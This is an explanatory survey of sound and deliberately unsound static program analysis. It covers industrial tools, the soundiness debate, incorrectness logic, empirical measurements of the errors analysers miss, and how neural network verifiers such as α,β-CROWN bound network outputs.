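Coverity's tool could skip anything that caused too many false alarms or took too long to analyse, including assembly code and whole functions or files. Skipping code also helped when the tool could not parse it, a problem that Coverity had not expected. Each C compiler accepts a slightly different language, and programmers treat whatever their compiler accepts as C. At one large networking company, an important header file declared a function whose two parameters were both called `a`. The C standard forbids this, but the customer's compiler allowed it, so the customer blamed Coverity's tool for rejecting the code.

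Coverity wrote programs to translate the dialects of 18 common compilers into something closer to standard C. Most often, these programs deleted the construct that caused the trouble. A sound analyser can't do that, because the deleted code might have changed a variable or caused an error. It has to support the construct or reject the program.

According to Bessey and colleagues, people start to ignore a tool when more than about 30% of its reports are false alarms. Real errors then get lost among the false alarms. Users who no longer trust the tool also dismiss complicated but correct reports, which makes the tool look even worse. Coverity aimed for a false alarm rate below 20% in its established checks, and it usually chose raising fewer false alarms over finding more bugs.

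Some of the alarms that customers called false were real. One programmer insisted that the C standard lets a program write one element past the end of an array. Another had written 12 bytes into an 8-byte array on purpose, to overwrite the next variable in memory. Coverity stopped reporting some kinds of error because users found the reports too hard to understand. For many years these included concurrency errors, even though they were not especially hard to find.

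Missed errors caused much less trouble with customers, because nobody saw them. A bug in the early research version made the tool ignore most uses of arrays for more than nine months. But customers did complain when the tool stopped reporting a few hundred errors they already knew about after an upgrade, and some planted bugs in their code to see whether the tool would find them.

Coverity's sales are good evidence that false alarms are a serious problem for users, but weak evidence that missed errors are not. A customer can count false alarms during a trial but can't count the errors that the tool missed, so a company gains more customers by reducing false alarms than by reducing missed errors.

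### Google and Facebook

Google judges its analysers by what programmers do with the warnings. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues, 2018) defines an "effective false positive" as any warning after which the developer takes no positive action. A correct warning counts as one if the developer doesn't understand it. One check warned about calls to a text-formatting function that accepted only the placeholder `%s`. About once a week, a developer reported that the check was wrong, though it was right every time. The complaints stopped when the team reworded the warning to mention the restriction.

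Google allows at most 10% effective false positives among the warnings it shows during code review, when a colleague examines a change before it enters the shared code. It allows none for checks that stop a program from compiling. These limits favour simple checks. In 2018 Google had no system for following data between procedures across its two billion lines of code, and Sadowski and colleagues thought building one would cost too much while many simple checks remained to be written. They add that the trade-off may be very different for aircraft or medical devices.

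Google's engineers also left many real errors unfixed. In a company-wide effort in 2009, they reviewed 3,954 warnings from the Java analyser FindBugs. They filed bug reports for 44% of the warnings but fixed only 16%. A company loses little when an analyser misses errors that its engineers wouldn't have fixed anyway.

Some of the resistance to analysers has nothing to do with soundness. Facebook found that the timing of a report can matter as much as its accuracy. It first ran its analyser Infer every night on its whole Android app and assigned 20 to 30 of the resulting reports to developers. They fixed almost none, although the Infer team believed that fewer than 20% were false alarms. When Infer instead commented on each change during code review, with the same analysis and false alarm rate, developers fixed over 70% of the errors it reported. During a review, developers already have the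 code in mind, and the report is usually about something they have just written.

Facebook also accepted more false alarms where a missed error would do more harm. Its security analyser, Zoncolan, looks for ways an attacker's data could reach sensitive code. When it can't tell which function a call will run, it considers every possible one, as a sound analyser would. Facebook found 43.3% of its severe security bugs with Zoncolan, more than through either manual security reviews or bug bounties.

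### What developers say they want

In *What Developers Want and Need from Program Analysis*, Christakis and Bird (2016) surveyed 375 Microsoft developers. Of these, 90% would accept a false alarm rate of 5%, 47% would accept 15%, and 24% would accept 20%. The developers ranked false alarms near the top of their difficulties with analysers and missed errors near the bottom.

This seems to support the unsound tools. But when the surveyed developers had to choose directly, 49.3% preferred fewer false alarms even if the tool missed some real errors, and 50.7% preferred to find more errors despite the extra false alarms. The two results are compatible, since developers have more reason to complain about false alarms, which they can see, than about missed errors.

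Christakis and Bird also asked developers which commonly ignored features an analyser should not overlook. The top answers were exceptions, which interrupt a program's normal order of execution, and aliasing, where two names refer to the same memory. Many analysers ignore exceptions to save time and avoid false alarms, and Christakis and Bird found no sign that developers who wanted exceptions covered would accept many more false alarms. However, 79% of all respondents said they would add at least one kind of specification to their code to get better results, which supports Xie and colleagues' third prediction.

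### The soundiness manifesto

In 2015 Benjamin Livshits of Microsoft Research and nine other researchers published a manifesto, *In Defense of Soundiness*, in Communications of the ACM. They wrote that every realistic whole-program analyser they knew of was deliberately unsound in some ways. By "whole-program" they meant an analysis that follows data shared between all parts of a program, unlike one such as a type system that can check each part separately.

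Livshits and colleagues accept that an analyser could in principle treat every language feature soundly by assuming that a difficult feature might do anything. But it would then have to consider a huge number of impossible behaviours, which would make its results too imprecise to be useful. The analysis would often become too slow as well, because a modern analyser is fast only if the sets of possibilities it tracks stay small.

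Existing tools usually over-approximate the common features of a language and ignore a few difficult ones. An analyser for JavaScript, for instance, may assume that `eval`, which runs text as program code, does nothing unless it can work out what the text will be. The manifesto calls such an analysis "soundy", provided that experts recognise the ignored features as difficult and the analysis is designed to be sound about everything else.

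The manifesto lists some of the features that analysers commonly ignore:

| Language | Ignored features | What the analyser may miss |
|---|---|---|
| C and C++ | `setjmp` and `longjmp`, which jump back to an earlier point in the program; pointer arithmetic; "manufactured" pointers | Arbitrary changes to the program's memory |
| Java and C# | Reflection, which lets a program choose classes and methods by name while it runs | Much of the program's code |
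| Java and C# | JNI, Java's interface to code in other languages | Changes made by that code |
| JavaScript | `eval` and loading code while the program runs | Code that the program executes |
| JavaScript | Data passed through the web page's document | Connections between parts of the program |

Livshits and colleagues also criticised how researchers reported these choices. Researchers analysing Java typically wrote that they handled reflection "as in past work", and often didn't mention that they ignored code loaded at run time. A casual reader could easily conclude that the analysis was sound. Livshits and colleagues asked researchers to explain the general effects of their unsound choices, and to measure those effects on the programs they tested. One way is to run a program and check whether the analysis predicted its behaviour.

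Meyer uses "soundiness" slightly differently, to describe an analyser that developers build step by step and that is sound except for features it can't handle yet. This suggests that the gaps are temporary. Livshits and colleagues expect some to stay, because handling those features soundly would make the tool worse for most purposes.

### Reflection in Java

A short Java example shows why both ways of treating reflection can fail:

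```
Settings.limit = 10;
String name = readSetting("job");
Runnable job = (Runnable) Class.forName(name).newInstance();
job.run();
int share = 100 / Settings.limit;
```

The program reads the name of a class from a settings file, creates an object of that class and calls its `run` method. Suppose 500 classes in the program could be used this way. In practice the file always names `ReportJob`, whose `run` method divides by zero but never changes `Settings.limit`. Another of these classes, `ResetJob`, sets `Settings.limit` to 0.

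A sound analyser has no information about the file's contents, so it must allow for `job.run()` calling any of the 500 methods. It finds the error in `ReportJob`, but it also raises a false alarm that the last line may divide by zero, because it can't rule out that `ResetJob` ran. It loses precision about every other variable that any of the 500 methods can change. If somebody can add classes after the analysis, it must allow for methods beyond those 500.

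A soundy analyser may instead assume that the third line creates no object and that the call to `run` does nothing. It then correctly reports that the last line is safe. However, if nothing else in the program calls `ReportJob`, the analyser never checks that class, so it misses the division by zero there and any errors in methods that only `ReportJob` calls. In a large program built from plug-ins, such gaps can leave most of the code unanalysed. For example, Livshits and colleagues say that an analysis that doesn't handle reflection would probably leave out most of Eclipse, a programming environment.

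An analyser can avoid both failures if it knows the class name. If the program contained the text `"ReportJob"` instead of the variable `name`, the analyser would need to examine only one class. The user could also state that the file always names `ReportJob`, which somebody could confirm by reading it.

### Don't sound industrial analysers already exist?

Livshits and colleagues wrote that they knew of no sound whole-program tool that could analyse industrial-strength programs in a mainstream language. A year later, Smaragdakis, a co-author of the manifesto, went further in the abstract of a talk at the SPLASH 2016 conference, writing that no practical static analysis framework for real programs is sound in practice.

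Taken literally, these claims are hard to reconcile with Astrée, which Airbus used on hundreds of thousands of lines of C. Cuoq had defended sound analysers two years before the manifesto, though his examples all came from sequential C, in which a program does one thing at a time. Companies still sell sound analysers. TrustInSoft's *Guarantee Software Integrity with Sound Static Analysis* advertises one with no false negatives for car, aircraft and industrial software.

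The claims make more sense if they are about programs that may use every feature of their language. Astrée avoids the problem by rejecting programs that go beyond its subset of C. The manifesto objects that a tool for ordinary software would have to reject most programs if it did the same. Very few large JavaScript programs, for example, avoid `eval` altogether.

So the choice depends largely on whether the developers control how the code is written. Airbus could keep dynamic memory allocation out of its flight software, but Coverity had to analyse code its customers had already written and could not realistically ask them to remove every difficult construct first. Where developers can choose a restricted language from the start, the manifesto gives little reason to accept unsoundness.

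### Is "sound except for X" a useful claim?

A user learns very little from a claim of soundness with exceptions if every program uses the excluded features. Livshits and colleagues make this criticism themselves. If a JavaScript analysis is "sound modulo eval", they want to know whether the programs it will analyse use `eval` in complicated ways.

Their answer is measurement, but in 2015 they had little to work with. Researchers had studied the use of `eval` in JavaScript. But when Livshits and colleagues asked recognised experts for a reliable survey of how often C and C++ programs use dangerous features such as pointer arithmetic and unsafe type conversions, the experts couldn't name one.

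Even without such measurements, a user can check a particular program. If a search finds no use of reflection in a Java program or its libraries, "sound except for reflection" means the same as "sound" for that program. If the search does find uses, the user at least knows where the analysis may have gaps. An analyser could list these places with its results.

Developers can still use the label "soundy" to be vague about what their analyser ignores. The word sounds close to "sound", and its definition depends on which features experts recognise as difficult. Developers could call an analyser soundy whether it ignores one rare feature or five common ones. Livshits and colleagues tried to prevent this by reserving the word for analyses whose unsound choices are specific and well identified. But that works only if developers publish those choices, since otherwise users learn little more from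 "soundy" than from "unsound".

### What about attackers?

Livshits and colleagues list security analyses among the uses that can tolerate unsoundness. Xie and colleagues had earlier named security-critical software as a likely market for sound analysis, but the two groups probably had different tasks in mind.

A company that searches its own code for security flaws with a tool like Zoncolan benefits from every flaw the tool finds, even if it misses others. An app store that checks programs from strangers has a harder task, because a malicious programmer can choose where to hide harmful code. An analyser that ignores reflection may miss ordinary bugs that happen to be behind it, but a malicious programmer can deliberately put harmful code in a class that the app loads by a name it computes at run time.

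This complicates the manifesto's call for disclosure, because attackers can use a published list of ignored features to choose where to hide malicious code. Livshits and colleagues don't discuss this problem and mention only that researchers in computer security and other fields have been very receptive to unsound analyses. Their argument is reasonable for finding flaws in one's own code, but it doesn't justify approving an untrusted program just because a soundy analyser found nothing wrong.

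### Marking the results that are sound

Smaragdakis gave his slides the title *From Soundiness to Soundness*. He has since worked on analyses that are sound about part of a program and make clear which part. Consider an analysis that lists the classes of object a variable may refer to:

```
Runnable a = new ReportJob();
Runnable b = (Runnable) Class.forName(name).newInstance();
```

For `a`, the complete list is {ReportJob}. For `b`, a soundy analyser may return an empty list, which a reader could wrongly take to mean that `b` refers to nothing. In Smaragdakis's approach, an empty list means "no guarantee", and the analysis returns a non-empty list only if it can show that the list is complete.

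An optimising compiler could safely use these results to replace a call to `a.run()` with a faster, direct call to the method in `ReportJob`, while leaving `b.run()` unchanged. The results would be less useful for proving something about the whole program, because errors involving any variable marked "no guarantee" might go undetected.

If the program stores an object where unknown code can reach it, that code might replace it with something else. The analysis can give a guarantee for a variable only if it can rule this out, so it may give very few guarantees in a program full of reflection. But it won't present an incomplete list as complete.

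### Incorrectness logic

Smaragdakis's approach keeps soundness for some of the results. Peter O'Hearn, who worked at Facebook and University College London, instead looked for a theory that would suit existing bug finders, and published it in 2020 as "incorrectness logic".

O'Hearn started from Hoare logic, which Tony Hoare introduced in 1969 for proving programs correct. In their lecture slides on O'Hearn's paper, Bruni and Gori (2024), in *Program analysis*, compare the two logics. Let P be a set of states in which a program c may start, and let ⟦c⟧P be the set of all states in which it can end. A statement in Hoare logic, written {P} c {Q}, means that

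⟦c⟧P ⊆ Q.

Q is an over-approximation of the states the program can reach. A statement in incorrectness logic, written [P] c [Q], reverses this:

Q ⊆ ⟦c⟧P.

Here Q is an under-approximation. The program can reach every state in Q from some starting state in P, but it may also reach states outside Q.

Take this fragment, where x starts between 0 and 10 and y between 1 and 6:

```
if (x == 7) y = 0;
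z = 100 / y;
```

In incorrectness logic we can prove

[0 ≤ x ≤ 10 and 1 ≤ y ≤ 6] c [er: x = 7 and y = 0],

where "er" means that the program ends in an error. This is true because a run that starts with x = 7 and y = 3 ends that way. If we shortened the result to "er: y = 0", the statement would be false. It would then include the state x = 5 and y = 0, which the program can't reach.

The proof needs only one of the two paths through the `if`. A correctness proof can leave out details along a path but has to cover every path. In incorrectness logic, the reasoner must remember the details along a path but may forget some of the paths, as O'Hearn puts it on a slide that Bruni and Gori reproduce. An analyser based on this logic can therefore skip paths to save time without raising false alarms, though it may miss errors on those paths.

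Loops show the same trade-off. Bruni and Gori give an example in which x starts at 0, a loop adds 1 any number of times, and the program then fails if x is 242. An analyser that follows only two rounds of the loop correctly concludes that x can be 2, but misses the error. O'Hearn's logic also has a rule that works like induction. A proof that the program can always get from x = n to x = n + 1 shows that it can reach x = 242, without going through all 242 rounds.

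### Using the logic to find bugs

Infer's developers originally based it on a logic for proving that errors are absent, but Facebook used it to report errors. When a proof failed, Infer used rules of thumb to decide whether to report a bug. Le and colleagues built Pulse-X on a different logic, and they support its reports with a theorem that the errors are real.

Even so, Le and colleagues had to decide which errors were worth reporting. A function that writes to the address it receives will crash if that address is null. That is true of the function, but perhaps no caller ever passes it a null address. They call this a "latent" error, and Pulse-X normally doesn't report it. If a second function always passes a null address to the first, Pulse-X reports an error in the second function, because the error no longer depends on what calls it. Pulse-X does report latent memory leaks, since callers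 rarely cause them.

One OpenSSL bug shows why evidence is useful. Pulse-X reported that a function might use a null pointer after a request for memory failed. A maintainer called this a false alarm, because the helper function `app_malloc` stops the program in that case. But OpenSSL had two functions called `app_malloc`, and the one in its test code didn't stop the program. Pulse-X's report listed the steps that led to the error, including the call to this second version, and the maintainer then accepted that it was a bug.

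Meta added a slightly relaxed version of the reporting rule to its analyser, Pulse. The relaxed rule reduced false alarms enough for Meta to turn on checks for null pointers across millions of lines of code. Developers fixed over 80% of the errors these checks reported.

Incorrectness logic gives a bug finder a precise guarantee, but it doesn't replace the guarantee of a sound verifier. If Pulse-X reports nothing, the program may still contain errors.

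### The debate in 2025 and 2026

Researchers are still developing O'Hearn's idea. In *On Extending Incorrectness Logic with Backwards Reasoning*, Verbeek, Sefat and colleagues (2025) say it is appealing because bug finders often lack the formal foundations that verifiers have. *Partial Incorrectness Logic* (2025) explores a weaker version that doesn't require the program to be able to reach every state in the result. Hoare logic is often weakened in a similar way, to allow a program to run forever. Other researchers have designed logics that can prove both the presence and the absence of errors.

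In industry, sound and unsound analysers mostly serve different customers. AbsInt and TrustInSoft sell sound analysers mainly for safety-critical software, as Xie and colleagues predicted. For most other software, the manifesto still describes normal practice. Dimitrios Vardoulakis, who co-wrote it, observes in a blog post also titled *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later* that academics usually start from soundness, while industry quickly abandons it for speed and few false alarms.

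The strongest part of the manifesto is its demand that developers disclose and measure their unsound choices. A company can't weigh the three costs properly if it knows how many false alarms a tool raises but not how many errors the tool misses.

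## How many errors do deliberately unsound analysers miss?

Counting the errors that an analyser misses requires another way of finding them. The soundiness manifesto called for such measurements, and researchers have since made several. Some researchers run the analysed programs and check for behaviour that the analyser ruled out. Others use lists of known bugs or compare an analyser with a sounder version of itself. Most of this work covers deliberate gaps, not accidental bugs in the analysers' code.

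### Turning Clousot's assumptions into run-time checks

Clousot analyses programs for Microsoft's .NET platform using abstract interpretation, but it makes unsound assumptions to save time and avoid false alarms. Christakis, Müller and Wüstholz (2015), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Deliberate Unsoundness in a Static Program Analyzer*, compiled a list of these assumptions over two years by reading publications, testing the tool and questioning its designers. They turned most of the assumptions into runtime checks.

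One assumption is that integers never overflow. Take these two lines of C#, where a is a 32-bit integer:

```
a = a + 1;
assert int.MinValue < a;
```

Like the earlier analyser that misjudged u + 1, Clousot ignores wrap-around, so it raises no alarm. But if a is 2,147,483,647, the sum becomes −2,147,483,648, the smallest 32-bit integer, and the assertion fails. Just before the addition, Christakis and colleagues' tool inserts this check:

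(long)(a + 1) == (long)a + (long)1

The left side adds in 32 bits and then converts the result to 64 bits. The right side converts first, so it can't overflow. The two sides differ exactly when the 32-bit addition overflows, which Clousot's analysis doesn't account for. The inserted code logs the failure and lets the program continue.

The researchers applied this technique to 978 methods (the C# term for functions) in six open-source projects, including a password-hashing library and a Scrabble game. A third of the methods needed no checks, so Clousot had analysed them soundly as far as these assumptions go, but many of those were very short and did little more than read or set a value. The projects' own tests ran 396 of the remaining 652 methods, and at least one assumption failed in 55 of those 396 (14%). The rate ranged from 2% to 26% across projects.

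| Clousot's assumption | Places the tests reached | Places where it failed |
|---|---|---|
| A method marked as "pure" returns the same value each time | 429 | 22 |
| A static field that refers to an object is never null | 71 | 17 |
| Two references lead to different objects unless the code shows otherwise | 63 | 16 |
| An object is in a valid state when one of its methods starts | 152 | 7 |
| Integer arithmetic never overflows | 199 | 4 |
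| A call changes only the data that Clousot's rules of thumb predict | 242 | 3 |
| The code that handles an exception never runs | 1 | 1 |
| Three other kinds | 144 | 0 |

Christakis and colleagues examined all 70 places where an assumption had failed. For each one, they considered every path through the method and every input, including those the tests had not tried. They found no error that Clousot had missed because of a failed assumption. The four overflows, for example, were all in one loop of the password-hashing library, in code where the programmer had switched off overflow errors and probably wanted the numbers to wrap round. Other failures did no harm because the method never used the affected value again.

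This is reassuring about Clousot, but 70 cases is a small sample. If one failed assumption in 25 hid an error, a random sample of 70 would contain no such case about 6% of the time. The 70 cases were also closely related, since all 16 failures about references came from two classes that implement linked lists. Every test in the projects passed, so the developers had already fixed any errors those tests could reveal. The checks also left out some of Clousot's gaps, including concurrency and reflection.

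Clousot examines each method separately, which limits the damage a wrong assumption can do.

### Methods missing from call graphs

A call graph records which functions may call which others. Whole-program analysers use it to determine what code can run, so one missing call can make them skip a large amount of code.

Sui, Dietrich and colleagues compared call graphs with real executions in *On the Recall of Static Call Graph Construction in Practice* (2020). They used Doop, an analysis framework for Java, to build call graphs for 31 real programs. They ran each program's own tests and a set of automatically generated ones, and recorded every method that ran. Recall is the share of these methods that the call graph shows as reachable. Median recall was 0.884, so in a typical program Doop missed about 12% of the methods that ran.

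*An Investigation into the Unsoundness of Static Program Analysis* (Sui, 2021), a longer account, breaks the misses down by cause. On average, reflection that calls a method by name could explain only 8% of them, although it was the most obvious suspect. Creating an object from the name of its class, as in the earlier `ReportJob` example, could explain 21%. Objects supplied by native code, which is written in a language other than Java, could explain 40%. Calls made by the Java virtual machine, the software that runs Java programs, could explain 52%. For example, the virtual machine calls the code that sets up a class when a program first uses that class. No line of the program calls this code, so an analyser that looks only for calls in the program won't find it. The percentages overlap because a missed method can have several possible causes.

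Even printing a line of text can involve such a gap. Java's library turns the characters into bytes with an encoder, which it obtains through a chain of objects, two of which it creates by reflection. Doop failed to follow the whole chain, so it omitted the encoder's method from its call graph.

The encoder is part of Java's standard library, as were most of the missed methods. On average, only 21% were in the application or third-party libraries. The 12% figure therefore mostly reflects gaps in code that the developer wasn't trying to check. A missed method may also contain no errors. But a gap in the library can make the analyser miss a call back into the application.

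Doop can handle more of these features with its reflection support turned on. This raised the median recall from 0.884 to 0.935, but the analysis finished within the six-hour limit for only 20 of the 31 programs. That fits the manifesto's argument that treating every difficult feature soundly makes an analysis too slow.

Another tool might give quite different results. In *Judge* (2019), Reif and colleagues tested Doop and three other Java frameworks, Soot, WALA and OPAL, on the language features that tend to cause unsoundness. The frameworks supported such different features that the researchers thought comparing their call graphs was meaningless, even when two frameworks used the same basic algorithm. Reif (2021) reports in *Novel Approaches to Systematically Evaluating and Constructing Call Graphs for Java Software* that all four lacked support for many features common in real programs.

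### Why tests give only a lower bound

Let R be the set of methods that can run in some execution of a program, T the set that ran during the tests, and G the set that the call graph includes. Everything in T is also in R, so

T \ G ⊆ R \ G,

where T \ G means the methods in T that are not in G. Every miss that the tests reveal is therefore a real one, and there may be more among the methods that the tests never ran. Further tests can add to the number of known misses but can't reduce it. The same is true of the 55 methods in which Clousot's assumptions failed, because the tests never ran 256 of the methods that contained checks.

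The lower bound applies to the number of missed methods, not to the percentage. Suppose 1,000 methods can run, the tests run 500 of them, and the call graph omits 60 of those 500, or 12%. The true share of missed methods is 6% if the graph includes all the other 500 methods and 56% if it omits them all.

The percentage depends on the tests. Sui found that Doop missed about 14% of the methods run by the programs' own tests but 10% of those run by generated tests, probably because people write tests that use more of Java's dynamic features. Sui also collected error traces, which list the calls that led to a failure, from programmers' online posts. Doop missed 11 of the 15 calls in that small sample.

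### Bugs that programmers had already found

A missing method or a failed assumption may or may not cause an analyser to miss an error. Habib and Pradel counted missed bugs directly in *How Many of All Bugs Do We Find?* (2018). They ran three widely used bug detectors on 15 Java projects with 594 known bugs. They checked every apparent match by hand, because a detector may raise a warning near a bug for an unrelated reason. The detectors missed over 95% of the bugs. Habib and Pradel repeat this result in *Neural Bug Finding* (2019).

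This does not mean that unsoundness caused the detectors to miss 95% of the errors they were looking for. Even a sound analyser for runtime errors, for example, has no reason to report that an online shop gives customers the wrong discount.

Some of the 594 bugs matched no pattern that any detector looked for. Variants of the existing detectors could have found some others. A detector that has no rule for a certain mistake isn't making an unsound assumption about it, so adding a rule may help where a more careful analysis would not. A missed bug is relevant to soundness only if the detector looks for that kind of bug. *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Static C Code* (Lipp, Banescu and Pretschner, 2022) likewise counts a weakness as missed only if the analyser should have been able to find it.

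Lists of known bugs can also make a detector look worse than it is. If a project's developers already use the detector, they may fix the errors it finds before anyone records them as bugs. The list then contains mainly the errors that the detector misses.

### Switching unsoundness on and off

The most direct way to measure how many errors an analyser misses because of an unsound choice is to run it with and without that choice. Heo, Oh and Yi (2017), in *Machine-Learning-Guided Selectively Unsound Static Analysis*, did this for two common shortcuts in analysing C: following each loop for only one pass, and ignoring calls to unknown library functions. They also built a third version that uses the shortcuts only where they seem harmless.

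This example is based on one of theirs:

```
char *s = "hello";
for (i = 0; s[i] != 0; i++)
    ;
n = read_number();
for (i = 0; i < n; i++)
    ;
c = s[i];
```

The text fills positions 0 to 5 of the array, including the zero that marks its end. The upper loop stops at that zero, so it never reads past the end. The lower loop leaves i equal to n, a positive number chosen by the user, so the last line reads outside the array if n is 6 or more.

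A sound interval analysis gives i the range [0, ∞] in both loops, because an interval can't represent the fact that i stops at the end of the text. It therefore raises a false alarm about the upper loop and a true alarm about the last line. An analyser that follows only one pass of each loop calculates that i is at most 1 and raises neither alarm. The best choice here is to restrict the analysis to one pass in the upper loop only.

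Heo and colleagues trained a classifier to make this choice, using programs whose errors were already known. They analysed each program without shortcuts, then again with the shortcut applied to one loop or library call at a time. If the shortcut reduced the number of false alarms without changing the number of true ones, they labelled that loop or call harmless. They described each harmless one by features such as whether a loop's condition tests for zero or depends on outside input. The classifier learned what the harmless cases had in common, and the analyser used the shortcut only on loops and calls that resembled them.

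They tested the method on buffer overflows, in which a program accesses memory past the end of an array, and format-string errors, in which a program lets outside text control a function such as `printf`. For each program, they trained the classifier on the other programs.

| Loops and library calls | Overflows found, of 138 | False alarms | Format-string errors found, of 106 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
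| No shortcuts | 118 | 677 | 106 | 273 |
| Shortcuts where they seem harmless | 100 | 264 | 92 | 28 |
| Shortcuts everywhere | 33 | 104 | 16 | 5 |

(For format-string errors, only library calls varied.)

Using the shortcuts everywhere worked poorly for overflows. The analyser missed 85 of the 118 errors, and users still had to read about four alarms for each real error, compared with nearly seven without shortcuts. The selective version found three times as many errors, with fewer than four alarms for each. Which shortcuts it used also mattered, not just how many. When Heo and colleagues chose the same proportion of shortcuts at random, the analyser found only about 79 overflows, with roughly as many false alarms.

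These results cover particular shortcuts on a small set of programs. Most of the programs in the overflow test had fewer than 2,000 lines. In the format-string test, 65 of the 106 errors were in a single program. The version with shortcuts everywhere found none of those 65, and the selective version found all of them. In the other programs, they found 16 and 27 of the 41 errors, respectively, a much smaller difference. The version without shortcuts was not fully sound either. It ignored some other operations, such as those on individual bits, and missed 20 overflows.

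The selective version also missed errors when dangerous code resembled harmless code. It had learned that loops over fixed text are usually safe, so it missed an overflow in one such loop after an earlier line had corrupted the text. It did report the error in the earlier line, and fixing that error would have prevented the overflow too. Heo and colleagues say that most of the errors it missed shared a cause with one it reported.

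Utture, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Striking a Balance*, applied a similar idea to call graphs. They trained a program to remove calls that probably can't happen, which reduced the share of false alarms among a null-pointer analyser's warnings from 73% to 23%. The program may also remove real calls, and the analyser could then miss the errors they lead to.

Learned shortcuts are harder to disclose than fixed ones. Users who are told that an analyser follows each loop for one pass can look for loops where this matters. If a classifier chooses which loops to follow for one pass, telling users so is of little use unless the analyser also lists those loops.

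## What does a neural network verifier claim to prove?

Neural network verifiers apply the methods of sound program analysis to a different kind of program. A feed-forward network takes a list of numbers, such as the brightness values of an image's pixels, and passes it through a fixed series of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a table of weights W, adds a list of constants b, and usually applies a simple function to every result. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero:

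ReLU(z) = max(0, z).

Training sets the network's weights and constants, called its parameters. In a classifier, the last layer produces a score for each class, and the network usually predicts the class with the highest score.

A verification query consists of a set X of inputs, a network f and a condition ψ on the output. The verifier tries to prove that

for every x in X, ψ(f(x)) is true.

*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) explains that tools usually look for a counterexample, an input in X for which the condition fails. If a tool shows that there is none, it has proved the property. If it finds one, anybody can check it by running the network on that input. If it does neither, it answers "unknown" or runs out of time.

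### Two kinds of query

The most studied property is local robustness, which means that small changes to an input don't change its classification. Let x₀ be an image that the network correctly assigns to class c, and let f_j(x) be the score of class j. The network is robust around x₀ if

for every x with |x_i − x₀_i| ≤ ε for all i, f_c(x) > f_j(x) for every j ≠ c.

Here i runs over all the numbers in the image. With ε = 1/255, every colour value in an ordinary digital image can go up or down by one step. A small image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 such values, so the query covers up to 3³⁰⁷² different images, far too many to test.

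Queries about aircraft collision avoidance start from a rule instead of an example. ACAS Xu is a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn, and researchers have long tested verifiers on a set of 45 small networks built for it. Each network has 300 ReLU units and five inputs, which describe the positions, directions and speeds of two aircraft. The five outputs score the possible advisories, and the network selects the one with the lowest score. One property requires that "clear of conflict" not have the lowest score when another aircraft is straight ahead and flying towards this one. The input set is a range of physical situations, and a pilot could understand and agree with the condition.

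### A network small enough to check by hand

Written as a program, this network has one input, two ReLU units and one output:

```
h1 = max(0, x);
h2 = max(0, -x);
y = h1 + h2;
```

Suppose x can be any real number from −1 to 1, and we want to prove that y is less than 1.5. The property is true because y is the absolute value of x, so it never exceeds 1.

The simplest form of bound propagation is the interval analysis used earlier for programs. Both x and −x lie in [−1, 1]. ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so the verifier can apply it to the two ends of each interval, which puts h1 and h2 in [0, 1]. Their sum, y, is therefore in [0, 2]. This interval contains 1.5, so the verifier can't prove the property. For y to be 2, x would have to be both 1 and −1, but interval analysis can't rule this out, just as it couldn't for x − x.

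Suppose the verifier now splits the input set at 0. If x is in [−1, 0], then h1 is 0 and h2 is in [0, 1], so y is in [0, 1]. If x is in [0, 1], then h1 is in [0, 1] and h2 is 0, so y is in [0, 1]. The two halves cover every allowed input, so y is always at most 1 and the verifier has proved the property.

Larger networks work the same way. If a layer's inputs lie between l and u, its outputs before the ReLU lie between

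W⁺l + W⁻u + b and W⁺u + W⁻l + b,

where W⁺ keeps only the positive weights and W⁻ only the negative ones. To get the smallest possible output, the rule combines positive weights with the smallest inputs and negative weights with the largest. Every real output must lie between the two results, so the step is sound.

Verifier designers have also borrowed more precise domains from program analysis. *Analyzing Deep Neural Networks with Symbolic Propagation* (2019) lists zonotopes and polyhedra alongside intervals. A zonotope represents each variable as a constant plus multiples of shared unknowns. For example, if x = e, where e lies in [−1, 1], then −x = −e, and their sum is exactly 0. According to the textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), researchers first used zonotopes on neural networks in 2018.

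### Replacing ReLU with straight lines

The verifier α,β-CROWN, which has won the field's annual competition every year since 2021, keeps track of how values depend on the inputs by using linear bounds. Suppose the input z of a ReLU unit lies in [l, u], where l is negative and u is positive. Then

λz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

for any λ from 0 to 1. The upper line joins the two ends of ReLU's graph, and the graph never rises above it because it bends upwards. The lower line is safe because ReLU(z) is at least 0 and at least z, so it is also at least λz, a weighted average of the two. If z can't change sign, the verifier doesn't need to approximate, since ReLU(z) is exactly z or exactly 0.

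In the example, both units have inputs in [−1, 1], so

h1 ≤ (x + 1)/2 and h2 ≤ (1 − x)/2.

When we add these, x cancels and y ≤ 1, so the linear bounds prove the property without splitting. CROWN does this for whole networks. It works backwards from the output, replacing each unit with one of its lines, until it has a linear formula in the original inputs. For an upper bound, it uses a unit's upper line if the unit's coefficient in the formula is positive and its lower line if the coefficient is negative.

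The choice of λ can change the bound a lot. For a lower bound on y, choosing λ = 1 for h1 and λ = 0 for h2 gives y ≥ x, which only shows that y is at least −1. Choosing λ = 0 for both gives the exact answer, y ≥ 0. The α in the tool's name refers to these slopes, which the tool adjusts with the kind of gradient method used to train networks. A poor choice makes the bounds looser but never unsound, because every slope from 0 to 1 gives a valid line.

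### Branch-and-bound

Sometimes even the best lines are too loose. Consider a second network, whose output is

t = ReLU(x + 0.5) − ReLU(x),

again with x from −1 to 1. The largest value t can take is 0.5, so suppose we want to prove that t is less than 0.6. The upper line for the first unit is 0.75(x + 1), and the lower line for the second is λx. Together they give

t ≤ 0.75 + (0.75 − λ)x.

The best choice, λ = 0.75, only proves that t ≤ 0.75.

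The verifier can now split on the sign of the second unit's input. If x is at most 0, the second unit outputs 0. The first unit's input lies in [−0.5, 0.5], so its new upper line is (x + 1)/2, which is at most 0.5. If x is at least 0, neither unit changes its input, so t = (x + 0.5) − x = 0.5. Both cases give t ≤ 0.5, which proves the property.

Branch-and-bound repeats this process. The verifier computes bounds, sets aside every case in which they prove the condition, and splits the remaining cases again. α,β-CROWN also uses what each case assumes about a ReLU's input. If the input is at least 0, for example, the tool adds β times that input to the upper bound. Any β of 0 or more is sound, because the added term can't be negative in that case, and the tool searches for the β that gives the tightest bound. It can process thousands of cases at once on a graphics processor (GPU).

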